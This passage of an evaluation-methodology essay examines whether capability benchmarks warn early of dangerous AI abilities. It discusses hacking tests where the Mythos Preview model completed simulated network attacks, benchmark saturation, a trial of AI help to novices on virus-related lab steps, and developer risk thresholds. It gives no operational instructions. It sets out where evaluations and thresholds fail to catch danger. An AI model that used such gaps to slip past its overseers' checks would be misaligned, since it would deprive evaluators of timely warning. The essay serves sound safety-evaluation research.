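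In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz disagrees that the model broke the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. But he thinks that developers' renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break, and that hacking ability had crossed a frightening threshold. On this view, evaluators might have had more warning if they had tracked the size of training runs as well as test scores. Barnett and Thiergart also list, as one of the assumptions behind a forecast, tracking everything that contributes to a model's ability.

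Scores on the hardest tests rose with almost no warning. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network from the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had done so. On CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% and Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Scores on such tests stay at zero while models master the individual steps, so the scores may not rise until the danger is already present.

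Many of the easier tests had the opposite problem, since the best models already scored close to full marks. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they compared the two on these tests and partly because some results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The difference became clear after researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The seven-month estimate therefore benefits from hindsight, since an evaluator in March would have had worse tests.

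Attackers also need to find new flaws, and Epoch AI knew of no test of this skill with room left to measure progress. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free AI use to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

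The most useful warning came from testing the finished model and holding it back. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, developers on that trend would have needed about seven months to catch up, and a developer already three months ahead of it would have needed about four. Defenders had roughly that long to repair their software because Anthropic restricted access. An indicator that moves only once the dangerous model exists can therefore still help against misuse, but it would help much less against a model that could cause harm inside the company that trained it.

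### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when its scores can no longer rise as ability increases. This happens gradually. Suppose a model's ability starts equal to the difficulty of a test's questions on the item response theory scale, and each doubling of ability adds 1 on that scale. If ability doubles every four months, the scores would be as follows.

| Months | Doublings since the start | Score | Gain over the last eight months |
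|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | |
| 8 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 16 | 4 | 98.2% | 10 points |
| 24 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 points |

Ability grows at the same rate throughout, but on a 100-question test, chance could easily hide the last gain. The score would not clearly change over eight months of progress, which is the whole lead time in the earlier example.

Faulty or impossible tasks can also put a benchmark's real ceiling below 100%, as on SWE-bench Verified. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its 898 software flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. By that standard, a model that scores 60% has already done more than nine-tenths of what is possible and has little room to improve.

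METR's time horizon has had the same problem. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that its test was nearly saturated and that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress. If an alarm had been set at 24 hours, the model might have been well past it or almost nine months short of it. In January, Cotra had made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March Cotra felt that was much too conservative.

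Developers' own tests can also saturate. *wunan's shortform* quotes a complaint that all the tests of AI research ability in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, and so gave very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

Saturation delays a warning because evaluators can't measure further progress until they have written a harder test. The first model to take the new test may already be above the alarm level, in which case evaluators get no advance notice and have no earlier scores to show how fast ability was rising. To avoid this, they have to write the next test while models still fail most of the current one and run both for a while.

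A very hard test gives little warning if it counts only complete success, but partial credit can help. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model up to 16 points for each flaw, depending on how much control the model gains over the program. Scores can then rise before any model completes the full attack.

### High biology scores and a laboratory trial

In hacking, the danger arrived sooner than the trend in test scores suggested. In biology, the reverse may be true, because high scores came first and a comparable improvement in laboratory work did not immediately follow. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, although it made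 no clear difference on one long-answer test about viruses.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

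Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Growing cells went well for 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't rule out a worrying effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

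The participants used models that were current in mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. None of the Mythos models existed yet, so the result can't show that current models are equally unhelpful in a laboratory.

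The benchmarks may have been a false alarm, or they may have moved before models could provide practical help. Anthropic's later judgements fit the second explanation better. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a threshold it calls CB-1. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which is the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic did not repeat the trial to reach these conclusions, and a new trial with current models would be much better evidence of how long the delay was.

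Such trials are slow. This one began on 26 June 2025 and its results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. A delay that long would use up the entire lead time in the worked example before anyone had begun to respond. Laboratory trials are therefore better for checking what a quicker test's results mean than for giving warning.

Anthropic tests for the CB-2 threshold by watching experts work with a model on difficult problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the November results for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. But he expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and cause a step change,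 and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

He also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, nobody can calculate a lead time. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that developers commit in advance to several levels below the final threshold. At present, developers can cite any missing skill to argue that a model has not crossed the final threshold. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would be enough to require more precautions, and a developer would have to justify not taking them. This would help if danger builds gradually, but a sudden jump in capability could pass several levels at once.

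### The record that would settle how much warning to expect

These two cases don't establish a typical lead time. In one, a general warning came a year ahead and a specific one about two months ahead. In the other, nobody has established when, or whether, the danger arrived. The cases also don't show whether untargeted indicators give more notice than targeted ones, because developers had reasons to improve their scores on most of the hacking tests in Epoch AI's index, which are public or appear in developers' own announcements.

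To build a useful record, evaluators would publish each indicator's alarm level before the outcome is known, along with the event it should precede and how much warning they expect it to give. They would then record when a model crossed the level, when the event happened and how long the response took. The record would have to include alarms that were not followed by danger, dangers that came without an alarm, and the dates on which unreleased models crossed each level, since public releases can come months later. For each ability, evaluators would track one popular test and one that no developer had reason to train on.

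Evaluators could get a rough answer sooner by running old models on old tests. For example, they could find when a model first scored above 50% on each hacking test from 2024 and 2025, and measure how long that was before the first complete attack on Cooling Tower. With enough tests, some scores will have risen at the ideal time by luck, so evaluators would have to choose indicators using one set of events and check them on another.

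Developers also need to keep their definitions fixed, or at least report results against the old ones. Anthropic updated its thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons in its August 2026 risk report. Such changes can be justified, but an indicator's record is of little use if the definition of the event it should predict has changed.

Even a careful record will contain few cases for a long time. If ten indicators all moved at least six months before the danger, evaluators could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of similar indicators would fail to do so. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, but one unusually strong model can make many indicators fail at once. Barnett and Thiergart add that few generations of models may remain before dangerous ones arrive. Evaluators could collect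 cases faster by including harmless abilities, such as solving a new kind of mathematics problem, and checking whether the expected precursors came first and by how long.
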